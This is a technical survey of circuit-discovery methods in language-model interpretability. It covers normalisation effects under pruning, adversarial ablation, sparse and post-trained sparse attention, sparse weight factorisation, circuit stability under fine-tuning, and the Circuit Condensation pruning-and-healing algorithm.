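Drori proposes a mechanism that could make circuits look smaller than they should. The normalisation before the final projection roughly divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the stream has size 10 and one node contributes 0.5 in the direction of the right answer. After normalisation, that contribution becomes 0.05. If pruning removes most other nodes and the stream shrinks to size 2, the same contribution becomes 0.25. A few nodes that have little influence in the full model can then determine the answer. The fitted logit scale in the OpenAI procedure can similarly amplify a weak preference.

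Measurements showed that the stream entering the final normalisation was smaller in the pruned models, which fits the first part of this account. The same mechanism might also explain why zero ablation gave Drori smaller circuits, since replacing activations with zeros should shrink the stream more than replacing them with averages. Interchange ablation should be less affected, because its closed edges still carry activations of about the usual size.

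To close the loophole, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers it divided its activations by, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so a good part of their small size had depended on the extra amplification.

The larger circuits were not reliably more faithful. Freezing the normalisation made circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suspects the tuned settings may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other. He still thinks freezing is the right thing to do. On these results, freezing removes one way for a circuit to reach a low loss without using the model's own computation, but others remain.

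### Ablating only some of the remaining nodes

A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar results in another kind of search and offered a more general explanation. In a large graph, a search can remove nodes that all matter but whose effects cancel. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the margin of the right answer, and two nodes outside it add 3 and −3. Ablating both nodes leaves the margin at 2, as in the full model, so both seem irrelevant. But ablating only the node that adds 3 lowers the margin to −1.

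The commenter proposes ablating a subset of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. The search chooses which nodes to keep, and a second optimiser, the adversary, chooses which of the others to ablate to maximise the loss. A milder version picks the subset at random. In the example, the circuit would then also have to keep the node that adds 3. The adversary needs restrictions, because it could otherwise exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. The commenter expects this scheme to remove the need to freeze the normalisation.

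Gao and colleagues had tried a related test in early experiments. They replaced closed nodes with activations drawn from ordinary training text instead of with averages, which made the test much harder to pass. They acknowledge that their circuits do not meet this stricter standard.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested adversarial ablation on a dense model with 67 million weights. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces that add up to the whole matrix, then searched for the pieces needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They ran the search with an adversary and without one, and scored both results under three kinds of ablation:

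| Search | Pieces kept | All others ablated | Others ablated at random | Others ablated by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Random ablation revealed no fault in the small circuit. A new prompt didn't either, since the same six pieces also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". The adversary reduced the probability of "her" to almost zero. Braun and colleagues believe the problem is likely to affect any search that selects parts with a mask and without an adversary. That would include nearly every frozen-weight search described so far.

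The adversarial result also needs careful interpretation, because an adversary can produce combinations that never occur when the model runs normally, for instance by leaving on everything that favours "his" and switching off whatever counters it. The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the circuit of 150, so they seem to play a part in the model's prediction, but they leave out the computation that suppresses other answers. A researcher could reasonably start with the six to learn where "her" comes from, but would need something closer to the 150 to predict what the model will do after an edit. Even the 150 are incomplete, because the adversary still lowered the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

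### Whether sparse training itself helps

Drori says that his results count against the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on sparse training. He ran his tests with zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. He now thinks that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would need about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The tests with the nonsense task, the changed roles and the same-gender prompts would be worth repeating with mean ablation on the OpenAI models, which are larger and have published weights.

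A poor pruning method makes the case for sparse training less certain, because both groups used pruning to measure circuit size. If the method can find small circuits that the model doesn't use, it may find them more easily in sparse models than in dense ones. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a search that passes some test of faithfulness, but choosing the test is difficult. He checked whether each circuit contained the 20 nodes whose removal hurt task performance most, and every circuit he examined did badly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text and had no clear meaning, so they may only keep activations in their usual range.

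Some evidence in favour of sparse training doesn't depend on task circuits, so a mask could not have distorted it. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) describes an automated pipeline in which a language model writes a short account of when a single weight matters and then checks the account on new text. The pipeline found such accounts for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Most weights in the sparse models still have no account, and knowing when a weight matters falls short of knowing what it does in a computation.

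The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights badly. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they looked for a way to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. Other researchers instead train an existing model further to make its attention sparse.

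The OpenAI group trained a sparse model alongside a dense one that was already trained, and connected the two with bridges before every attention layer and every MLP. In each bridge, one small map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training pushes the output of a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other toward the dense model's output. A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change its value and map the change to the dense model.

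Gao and colleagues tried this with a channel that records the type of quote. When they shifted the channel towards its value for a single quote, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" also changed the dense model's prediction as expected, but less steeply. These results show that a direction in the dense model's activations affects its answer as expected from the sparse node, but not that the dense model computes that direction through the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

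## Retraining a model first and searching it afterwards

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) avoided training a sparse model from scratch by starting from an existing one. They retrained it until its attention heads passed information between very few tokens, then searched it for circuits with the weights fixed. As with the OpenAI models, the training doesn't target any particular task. But here somebody might want to understand the original model, and the circuit comes from the retrained one.

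### Making attention sparse

In an ordinary attention head, every token attends at least slightly to every earlier token, because the softmax function that sets the attention weights never gives exactly zero. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each pair of tokens. If token i has the query q and token j has the key k, the gate is open with probability sigmoid(q · k). The head computes its usual attention weights, multiplies each one by its gate and adds up the values:

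output at token i = Σ [ gate(i, j) · attention(i, j) · value(j) ], summed over j

The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so the pretrained weights fit without changes. The gates also depend on the prompt, unlike a circuit's mask, which is the same for every prompt. Draye and colleagues call each pair of tokens an edge, but "link" is less confusing because this kind of edge joins two tokens within one head rather than two components.

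Training then solves

minimise the expected number of open links, subject to cross-entropy ≤ τ

where the cross-entropy is the model's average loss on ordinary text and τ is slightly above the original model's loss. In practice, the optimiser minimises links + λ · (cross-entropy − τ) and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and the pressure to close links increases. When the loss is above τ, the opposite happens. An extra KL term keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the original's.

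| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | An adapter |
| Training on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |
| Length of each text | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. Increases of 0.02 and 0.04 in the loss raise perplexity by about 2% and 4%, so the models predict text almost as well as before. These increases may somewhat understate the effect of sparsity, because the original models did not get the extra training. In a separate trial, Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse copy of Llama 3.2-1B on the same amount of text. On a test of finding a fact hidden in a long document, the dense copy scored 91.8% and the sparse copy 91.9%.

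With 0.22% of links open, a GPT-2 head uses fewer than ten links on average over a 64-token text. Some of the closed links probably had little effect already. The attention weights in an ordinary head must add up to 1, so even an inactive head has to put its attention somewhere. GPT-2's later layers direct much of their attention to the first token, which is a common sign of inactive heads. A gated head can close all its links instead, and in the second half of the sparse model almost no attention goes to the first token.

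### Circuits in the retrained model

Draye and colleagues searched for a circuit separately for each prompt. They replaced the activation of one head or link at a time with its activation from an altered prompt, and ranked each by how much this changed the logit difference. They then looked for the fewest top-ranked parts that accounted for 90% of the model's logit difference when they ablated everything else.

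On a task of copying the next letter of a repeated string, the circuit had 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. The other tasks for GPT-2 were IOI and choosing a year later than a given one. The tasks for OLMo were a longer version of IOI and completing the documentation of a Python function. Across these four tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the original models' circuits.

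The figure of 97 is less dramatic than it sounds, because retraining reduced the number of open links about 450-fold in GPT-2 and 230-fold in OLMo, and a closed link can't be part of a circuit. If those averages also apply to the task prompts, each circuit takes up a larger share of the open links than it did before retraining. The drop in the number of heads is better evidence of a simpler computation, because the training objective counts links and doesn't directly penalise the use of a head.

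The search method could also exaggerate the difference in circuit size. Michel and colleagues found that ranking parts one at a time works badly when parts can substitute for one another, and such substitution may be more common in the dense model. A stronger search might therefore shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones. Draye and colleagues also tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the two sizes in a ratio may come from different ablation methods.

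Sparse attention also helped with a different analysis, which traces how one learned feature influences another through the attention heads. The sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links to account for 90% of that influence. Tracing a single prompt took minutes instead of hours.

### Whether the sparse circuit matches the dense one

Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50% on IOI and the task with years. They then compared the open links in each sparse head with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding dense head. On 300 passages of ordinary text, 5% to 10% of the links matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads.

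They do not regard these differences as a failure, because they never aimed to preserve the dense circuit, which they consider too spread out to interpret. They expect a penalty on links to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, not just prune the dense model.

That answer is good for anyone who plans to use the sparse model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the original GPT-2, where about half of the most important heads are different. The overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how many heads are on each list, because two random sets of 10 heads out of 144 would share about 7%, while two random sets of 61 would share 42%. Retraining doesn't always change a circuit this much. Senthil Kumar reports that training aimed at one task produced circuits almost entirely contained in the one found in the original model with its weights frozen.

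### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

People usually fine-tune a model to improve its performance, without penalizing the size of its circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied models that had become better at tracking the entities in a text after being fine-tuned on mathematics. Mostly the same circuit did the tracking before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit with the fine-tuned weights, it outperformed the entire original model. Both versions of the model find the right entity by tracking its position, and most of the improvement came from handling that positional information better. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) made a similar case for circuits during training and across model sizes.

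Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that such studies often choose tasks the model can already do, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen an existing mechanism. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem, such as "26 * 15 =", on which the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had low accuracy before fine-tuning. They trained an adapter and, at regular points during training, used EAP-IG to find a circuit, keeping 5% of the edges.

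The circuits' edges changed two to three times as fast as their nodes on the three highlighted tasks. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers barely changed. The changes became smaller as training went on and accuracy improved.

The circuits from before fine-tuning reproduced more than 77% of the model's performance on every task, even though the model usually got the answer wrong. This complicates the comparison with the circuits from after fine-tuning, which explain mostly right answers. Some of the new edges may therefore belong to a new ability rather than to an old one that moved.

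Edges would also tend to change faster than nodes simply because a node with 20 edges can lose 19 and still be in the circuit. The same gap appears without any retraining in the pairs of circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues made to differ. On six tasks, the IoU between paired circuits was 49% to 67% for components but only 4% to 6% for edges.

### How much overlap to expect

Judging whether fine-tuning moved a circuit requires knowing how much circuits differ when the weights stay the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides one baseline by changing the form of a task and searching the same model again. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions, on prompts that contradict what the model has learned. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) tracks circuits for bias towards "us" and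 against "them" during further training on Shakespeare. For each pair of circuits, the table gives the share of one circuit's parts that also appear in the other, with IoU figures converted to the same scale.

| Comparison | Parts compared | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, variants of one task (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*) | Top 5% of edges | About 45% to 80% on average |
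| Base and instruction-tuned models, three families (*Rewired or Gated?*) | Top 50 edges | 56% to 76% |
| GPT-2 Small, before and after Shakespeare (*Localized, unstable, and entangled*) | Top 300 edges | 88% to 92% |
| GPT-2 Large, before and after Shakespeare | Top 300 edges | As low as 10% |
| Llama-2, before and after Shakespeare | Top 300 edges | As low as 2% |
| GPT-2, before and after sparse-attention training (Draye and colleagues) | Top heads | 40% to 50% |

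The overlap between base and instruction-tuned models falls within the range for a single model with different prompts, so by itself it is weak evidence of rewiring. The figures of 10% and 2% are much lower and suggest a real change in which edges matter most. But the most extreme results are not always consistent. After training on another dataset, Llama-3's circuit for "us" kept none of its original top edges, while its circuit for "us" and "them" combined kept 84%, which doesn't look like a wholesale rewiring of the model.

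The answer also depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are compared. All three families kept 8 of their top 10 edges, but only about 52% to 64% of their top 1,000. *Rewired or Gated?* therefore recommends choosing the cut-off in advance, since one could otherwise pick a cut-off to support either conclusion.

Overlap also doesn't show whether the shared edges still serve the same function. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) finds that base and instruction-tuned models share many top-ranked edges, and then tests each model's circuit in the other. A check of this kind made the entity-tracking result convincing.

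These studies suggest that a circuit's function is most likely to persist when the original model could already do the task and fine-tuning improved a step it used. Many of the circuit's components often persist too, even when the edges between them change. The exact list of edges is the least dependable, especially beyond the few strongest, and can change even when the weights stay the same.

### Circuits that go out of date

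Some researchers use circuits to guide training. They find the parts responsible for a task, freeze everything else and train only those parts, hoping to avoid damage to other abilities. This assumes that the parts that matter before training will still matter afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption by tracking circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B during fine-tuning. They measured how far a circuit had moved with

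distance = Σ | effect before − effect after |, summed over all edges

where an edge's effect is how much the logits change when it is ablated. Attention moved more than the MLPs. On a task that requires continuing a repeated pattern, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for the MLPs, in units of 10⁻⁵. On a set of factual questions, it was 1.15 and 0.46. Circuits moved even for tasks the model had already mastered. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that skills, which depend more on attention, are likely to move during training, while factual knowledge in the MLPs tends to stay put.

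However, the distance can be large even if the circuit keeps the same edges in the same order, for example if training doubles the effect of every edge. The kind of strengthening seen in entity tracking could therefore be mistaken for migration. Edge rankings are also noisier for attention than for the MLPs. When the researchers found circuits in the same weights using two random samples of the pattern task's data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for the MLPs. Some of the extra distance for attention may come from this noise.

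In a more direct experiment, they trained either the whole model, only 800 parts chosen from the original circuit, or only 800 parts chosen at random. On arithmetic, training the circuit parts worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the random parts. The benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones.

Training a model to forget something gave similar results. For the skill of continuing patterns, forgetting reached 95.5% with the circuit's parts and 95.2% with random ones. For facts about biology, the figures were 73.6% and 71.6%. The somewhat larger gap for facts fits the idea that MLP circuits stay in place, but two percentage points is too small a difference to support a general rule.

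The best evidence that the original circuit had gone out of date came from fine-tuning the whole model, finding a circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then returning to the original weights and training only the parts in that circuit. On arithmetic, this worked substantially better than training only the original circuit. The method is impractical because it requires training the model twice, but the result suggests that the choice of parts matters and that the original circuit missed some important ones. By the same reasoning, a circuit found after retraining may not accurately describe the model before retraining.

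### Replacing weights with sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found a way to make an existing model sparse with little or no retraining. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For an input h, the output is then

hW ≈ hAB = Σ (h · Aᵢ) Bᵢ, summed over i

where Aᵢ is a column of A and Bᵢ is a row of B. Each i is a unit that reads from a few inputs through Aᵢ and writes to a few outputs through Bᵢ. A circuit search can keep or ablate these units just as it would heads or neurons. An edge here is a single nonzero entry in A or B.

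The algorithm chooses A and B to minimise the average squared difference between hW and hAB on a sample of the model's activations, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. It alternates between updating A and B and doesn't train the rest of the network. The search that follows therefore keeps the weights fixed, but it runs on an approximation of the original model.

Comparing circuit sizes is risky because Yan and colleagues score each circuit against its own approximate model as it was before pruning. A crude approximation might do the task more simply than GPT-2 does, so its circuit could be small and score perfectly but describe GPT-2 badly. They therefore compare circuit sizes only when the approximate models' cross-entropy on ordinary text differs by at most 0.001 before any pruning.

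For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, the sparse factors raised the loss by 0.0009 after the algorithm had used 16,384 tokens. Transcoders, small networks trained to imitate part of a model using sparse features, needed about 2 million tokens to reach the same loss. At this matched loss, the sparse factors needed fewer edges on all four tasks, both to preserve the model's performance and, when the edges were ablated, to reduce it by a given amount. Yan and colleagues left out one method that never matched the others, but in a test on the much larger Qwen3.5-27B they kept two baselines that fell outside the 0.001 limit.

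To preserve GPT-2's full performance on the task with years under zero ablation, the sparse factors needed 12,303 edges, while a transcoder needed 184,320, or 15 times as many. This result falls outside the matched comparison because it uses a sparser pair of factors, which raised the loss by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder. Much of the difference also comes from how edges are counted. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, while a unit in these factors has 768 on average, so the transcoder's circuit has 48 features, about three times the roughly 16 units in the factors' circuit.

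Splitting a matrix into units isn't enough to produce this advantage. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations of the same matrix with dense factors. These reproduced GPT-2 almost perfectly but needed more edges than the sparse factors.

Even a close match in loss doesn't guarantee that the weights are close. When Yan and colleagues removed 75% of the entries, factors fitted to the weights alone were closer to W than factors fitted to activations, with a relative error of 0.37 instead of 0.42, but they predicted text less well.

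### What fine-tuning the factors adds

The small errors add up when every matrix is replaced. Yan and colleagues factorised all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, removing about 68% of the entries, and the loss rose to 3.90. They then fine-tuned the nonzero entries for 2,000 steps, keeping all the zeros in place so that no edges were added. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, lowering the loss to 3.44 and perplexity from about 49 to 31.

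For comparison, a sparse model trained from scratch with almost the same number of nonzero weights reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, while factorising and fine-tuning GPT-2 took 20.6 million. Anyone who already has GPT-2 therefore needs far less training, but the smaller figure excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2 itself. The sparse model was also only partway through its planned training.

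The two models' circuits were about equally small on the year and pronoun tasks. On IOI and the Python task, ablating the factorised model's circuits hurt performance, while ablating the sparse model's circuits did almost no damage. But the search of the sparse model could choose only MLP neurons, and IOI depends heavily on attention heads. The factorised model also has units in its attention matrices, so the difference may be due more to what each search could select than to the models.

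Fine-tuning also weakens the link to the original model. Each pair of factors starts as an approximation of a particular matrix in GPT-2, but fine-tuning trains the factors to predict text, and nothing in the objective keeps them close to GPT-2's weights or outputs. They may not have moved far, since the training was short and the learning rate very low, but the lower loss doesn't show whether they did. A KL term like the one Draye and colleagues used would at least keep the outputs close to GPT-2's.

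## Circuit Condensation: pruning and retraining in alternation

*Circuit Condensation*, an August 2026 preprint by Senthil Kumar, trains with a KL term that keeps the network's outputs close to the original model's. Unlike the sparse training of Draye and colleagues, the method retrains a model for one chosen behaviour and cuts edges as it goes. After each cut, it trains a small adapter to make the pruned network match the original model again, a step called healing.

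### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm uses interchange ablation and starts with every edge open and an adapter that has no effect yet. Each round has four steps:

1. Score every open edge with integrated gradients, as in EAP-IG.
2. Close the 30% of open edges with the lowest scores.
3. Train only the adapter, for up to 500 steps, to match the original model's output distribution through the edges that are left.
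4. Test the outcome on separate validation prompts. If it passes, save the mask and the adapter and continue from there. If it fails, restore the last saved state and halve the share of edges to cut, down to a minimum of 5%.

At the minimum, the algorithm can retry the healing up to three times before it stops. The condensed circuit, C1, is the smallest one that passed. The frozen control, C0, comes from the same loop without step 3.

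Unlike the lottery ticket procedure, the algorithm doesn't rewind weights, so the adapter keeps what it learned in each accepted round. The search is greedy. It never reopens an edge that it closed in an accepted round, so it may miss the smallest circuit.

### Ranking the edges again after each cut

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov averaged gradients over blends of two prompts' embeddings. Senthil Kumar instead blends at the gates, giving every open gate the same value t, so that an open edge carries t · a + (1 − t) · ã. At t = 0 the whole network runs on the altered prompt, and at t = 1 it is the current circuit. The gradient is averaged over five values of t, and the formula for the score is otherwise the same.

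On a 325-edge version of GPT-2's graph, in which each attention layer is a single component, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.545 with the measured effect of closing each edge, compared with −0.055 for a random ranking. The scores are therefore useful but rough, and pruning will probably cut some important edges early.

The algorithm recomputes the scores after every accepted cut because an edge's importance depends on which other edges are open. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers do little until the ordinary name movers are removed, so a ranking made only at the start would keep them near the bottom. Healing also changes the weights, which can make a surviving edge more important.

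Recomputing the scores doesn't help when two interchangeable edges both fall in the lowest 30% and the same cut removes both. If healing doesn't make up for losing them, the validation test has to detect the damage.

### The low-rank adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced this kind of adapter to make fine-tuning cheaper. They leave a pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

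W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted network starts out identical to the original. The rank, r, limits the update to using r directions in the layer's input and changing r directions in its output. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, although the full matrices had ranks as high as 12,288.

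Senthil Kumar uses a rank of 16 and sets α to 32, which doubles BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix in GPT-2, the adapter has 24,576 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but Circuit Condensation also adapts the MLPs. In GPT-2, this means adapting 48 matrices with 2.36 million trainable parameters, or 1.9% of the model's size.

The sum W₀ + (α/r) · BA has the same shape as W₀, so the adapter adds no components or edges to the graph. Researchers can therefore compare a circuit in the adapted model with one in the original edge by edge, and switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

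The adapter's 2.36 million parameters are still over a thousand times the 2,041 gates in GPT-2's edge mask. An adapter of this size could easily memorise the answers to the 2,000 training prompts. It also changes weights inside the components, and an edge count doesn't measure those changes. A circuit could therefore lose edges partly because the remaining heads and MLPs do more. In each of the four adapters that Senthil Kumar examined, the largest single updates were in MLP matrices.

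### Why healing does not train on the answers

Since the adapter can learn so much, its training target matters. Healing minimises

average over training prompts x of KL( p_orig(· | x) ‖ p_pruned(· | x) )

where p_orig is the original model's distribution over the next token and p_pruned is the pruned network's. Senthil Kumar avoids training on the right answers because the adapter could then relearn the task through whichever edges were left. Prasanna and colleagues had seen this happen when they retrained the parts of BERT that pruning had rejected.

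The three-edge network from earlier illustrates the difference. The original's margin was 2.7 on one prompt and −0.3 on another. If only two answers are possible, it gives the right one probabilities of 94% and 43%. A loss on the right answer keeps falling as both margins rise, so minimizing it favors correcting the original's mistake on the second prompt. The KL loss is lowest when the circuit also gives 94% and 43%. The one-edge circuit, with a margin of 2.4 on both prompts, gives 92% each time. Its divergence is 0.003 on the first prompt and 0.78 on the second, so healing would push its probability on the second prompt down toward 43%.

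However, the loop tests validation accuracy before accepting a cut and doesn't require low divergence. Healing also stops early once the circuit's accuracy is safely above the floor. The one-edge circuit would pass this test because it gets more prompts right than the original. Healing thus favours circuits that share the original's errors, but the loop can accept one that doesn't.

### What matching outputs leaves free

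Even a perfect match would constrain only the outputs. For example, on the first prompt of the three-edge network, a loss on the outputs is the same whether training doubled the first edge or quadrupled the third.

Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, gives some idea of how much a model's internal mechanisms can change. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared how GPT-2 and its distilled version, DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, continue a sequence of numbers. Both models have a head that detects the numbers, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by 33% in GPT-2 and by 88% in DistilGPT2. DistilGPT2 also seemed to do in one MLP what GPT-2 does in two, and it had no counterpart to one of GPT-2's heads.

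In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) measured the similarity between heads directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one, using a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. They paired heads whose ablation had similar effects on accuracy and compared each pair with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how well the similarities between prompts in one head's representations match those in the other's, and it is 1 when they match completely. Training on the larger model's answers raised the average CKA only from 0.37 to 0.41. With an extra loss that rewarded high CKA, the average reached 0.71.

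Both students were smaller than their teachers. In Circuit Condensation, every head starts out identical to its counterpart in the original model, so it may drift less. But the healing loss doesn't keep heads close to their originals, and changing a head can help the adapter compensate for what was pruned.

A loss on the internals would be easier to add here than in distillation, because each head already has a known counterpart in the original model. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) might work, since it ignores the overall scale of a head's output. It would let training strengthen an edge but penalise changes in which prompts the head gives similar outputs for. Senthil Kumar uses no such term, and acknowledges that matching the distribution constrains the outputs but not the internals.

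### Accepting a cut or undoing it

A cut has to meet two conditions. First, both the pruned circuit and the adapted model with all its edges open must stay within 0.05 of the starting accuracy on 2,000 validation prompts. Testing the open model is necessary because healing trains the adapter only through the pruned network, so the adapter could make a few edges work while ruining the rest of the model.

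To allow for sampling error, the algorithm requires the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on accuracy to meet the floor. On IOI, GPT-2 starts at an accuracy of 0.98, so the floor is 0.93. With 2,000 prompts, a circuit needs a measured accuracy of about 0.94 to pass.

The other condition is that the adapted model's perplexity on a fixed set of 320 prompts may not exceed 1.05 times the original's. This is a hard limit because performance tends to hold steady for many rounds and then collapse after a single cut. If perplexity were only a penalty in the loss, a large enough reduction in edges could outweigh the collapse, whereas the hard limit forces the algorithm to undo the cut. The algorithm also abandons healing midway if perplexity more than doubles.

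The limit of 1.05 protects general ability less well than it appears to. Half of the 320 prompts are Python documentation or IOI-style sentences, which resemble two of the behaviours under study. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the algorithm never uses, the adapted models' perplexity was 9% higher at the median and about 70% higher in the worst case. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Performance also fell on harder IOI prompts in three of the four model families.

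The limit also affects some models and tasks more than others. In Google's Gemma models, healing improves perplexity on the 320 prompts, so the limit rarely blocks a cut. In the other families, it blocks 15% to 20% of cuts. When the task is to complete Python documentation, accuracy can stay at 100% until the perplexity limit ends the pruning, so a looser limit might allow a smaller circuit.

### Four behaviours in eight models

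The method needs pairs of prompts with the same form and different right answers. Senthil Kumar used four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model has to do | What changes in the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Choose the name that is not repeated | A third name replaces the repeated one |
| Agreement | Match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are" | Singular and plural nouns swap, as in "the key to the cabinets" |
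| Induction | Complete a word pair that has already appeared four times | A different word follows the first word of the pair |
| Docstring | Give the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation | The parameters have other names |

The accuracy scores for IOI and agreement compare two possible answers, those for docstring four, and those for induction about 20.

The eight models are GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama 3.2, two of Gemma 3 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3, with up to 4 billion parameters. The graph grows quickly with depth, from 2,041 edges in GPT-2 to 43,993 in the largest Qwen3 model. Each combination of behaviour and model was run with three random seeds, and all 96 runs used the same settings.

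The median run evaluates on the validation prompts about 32 times, so its final circuit may be overfit to them. Senthil Kumar therefore held out another 1,000 prompts and scored each finished circuit on them once.

### From 2,041 edges to 58

For IOI in GPT-2, the first cut closes 612 of the 2,041 edges and leaves 1,429. If it passes, the second leaves about 1,000, the third 700 and the fourth 490. After nine such cuts, 82 edges would be left, and after ten

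2,041 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 58

which happens to be the median size of the condensed circuit. The three seeds gave circuits of between 54 and 71 edges, and the median accuracy on the reserved prompts was 0.94.

The real runs probably took more than ten rounds, since cuts shrink after a failure. Suppose the cut from 82 edges to 58 had failed. The algorithm would go back to 82 edges, restore the adapter saved with them and try closing 12 edges, then 6, then 4 if each attempt failed. The pseudocode never makes the cuts larger again, so reaching 58 would then take about seven cuts of 5%. Smaller cuts near the end leave less damage for healing to repair at once, but they require ranking and testing the edges many more times.

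### Running cost

Runs took a median of 2.95 hours on a single A100 GPU, ranging from 0.33 hours on GPT-2 to 17.5 on the largest Qwen3 model. Healing took only about 11% of the time, or some 20 minutes of a median run. Most of the rest was spent ranking the edges and testing the circuits, which the frozen control also requires. Draye and colleagues needed seven days on an H100, a newer GPU, to make GPT-2's attention sparse, but they could then use the one retrained model for every task, whereas Circuit Condensation has to be rerun for each behaviour.

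A smaller circuit makes up for some of this time later because it is faster to analyze. Closing each edge in turn to measure its effect on IOI took 137 seconds for 256 edges found in the original GPT-2 and 38 seconds for an earlier condensed circuit of 70 edges. At 99 seconds saved per analysis, it takes about 12 repeats to make up for even a 20-minute run. Far fewer repeats are needed when edges are tested in pairs, because 256 edges form 32,640 pairs and 70 edges form 2,415.

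## Matching the two searches, and the difference in circuit size

Senthil Kumar attributes the small circuits to training the weights, not to the search that decides which edges to cut. The main evidence is the frozen control, C0, produced by the same loop without healing. C0 has more edges than the condensed circuit, C1, in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and is 7.4 times larger on average. Training may not explain the whole difference if the two runs also differed in other ways.

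### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both searches need to use the same graph, prompts and ablation rule, and the same methods for ranking edges, cutting them and deciding when to stop. Both circuits should meet the same accuracy floor, measured against the same model, and both searches should get the same amount of tuning and computation.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardised several of these conditions for searches with fixed weights. The benchmark uses the same prompts and the same altered version of each prompt for every method, and it keeps some test prompts private. To put circuits made of different parts on one scale, it counts a component as all the edges that leave it and a single neuron as a proportional share of those edges. It scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

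Senthil Kumar instead sets an accuracy floor and compares the smallest circuits that meet it. The table shows how well C1 and C0 match.

| Condition | Equal? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, prompts, ablation rule | Yes | |
| Ranking | Same method | C1's scores come from the adapted weights |
| Cuts | Yes | Start at 30% and halve after a failure |
| Accuracy floor | Nearly | 0.05 below the accuracy of each circuit's own full model |
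| Perplexity limit | No | Can only block cuts for C1 |
| Tuning | Yes | One set of settings for all runs |
| Training | No | Up to 500 steps per cut for C1, none for C0 |
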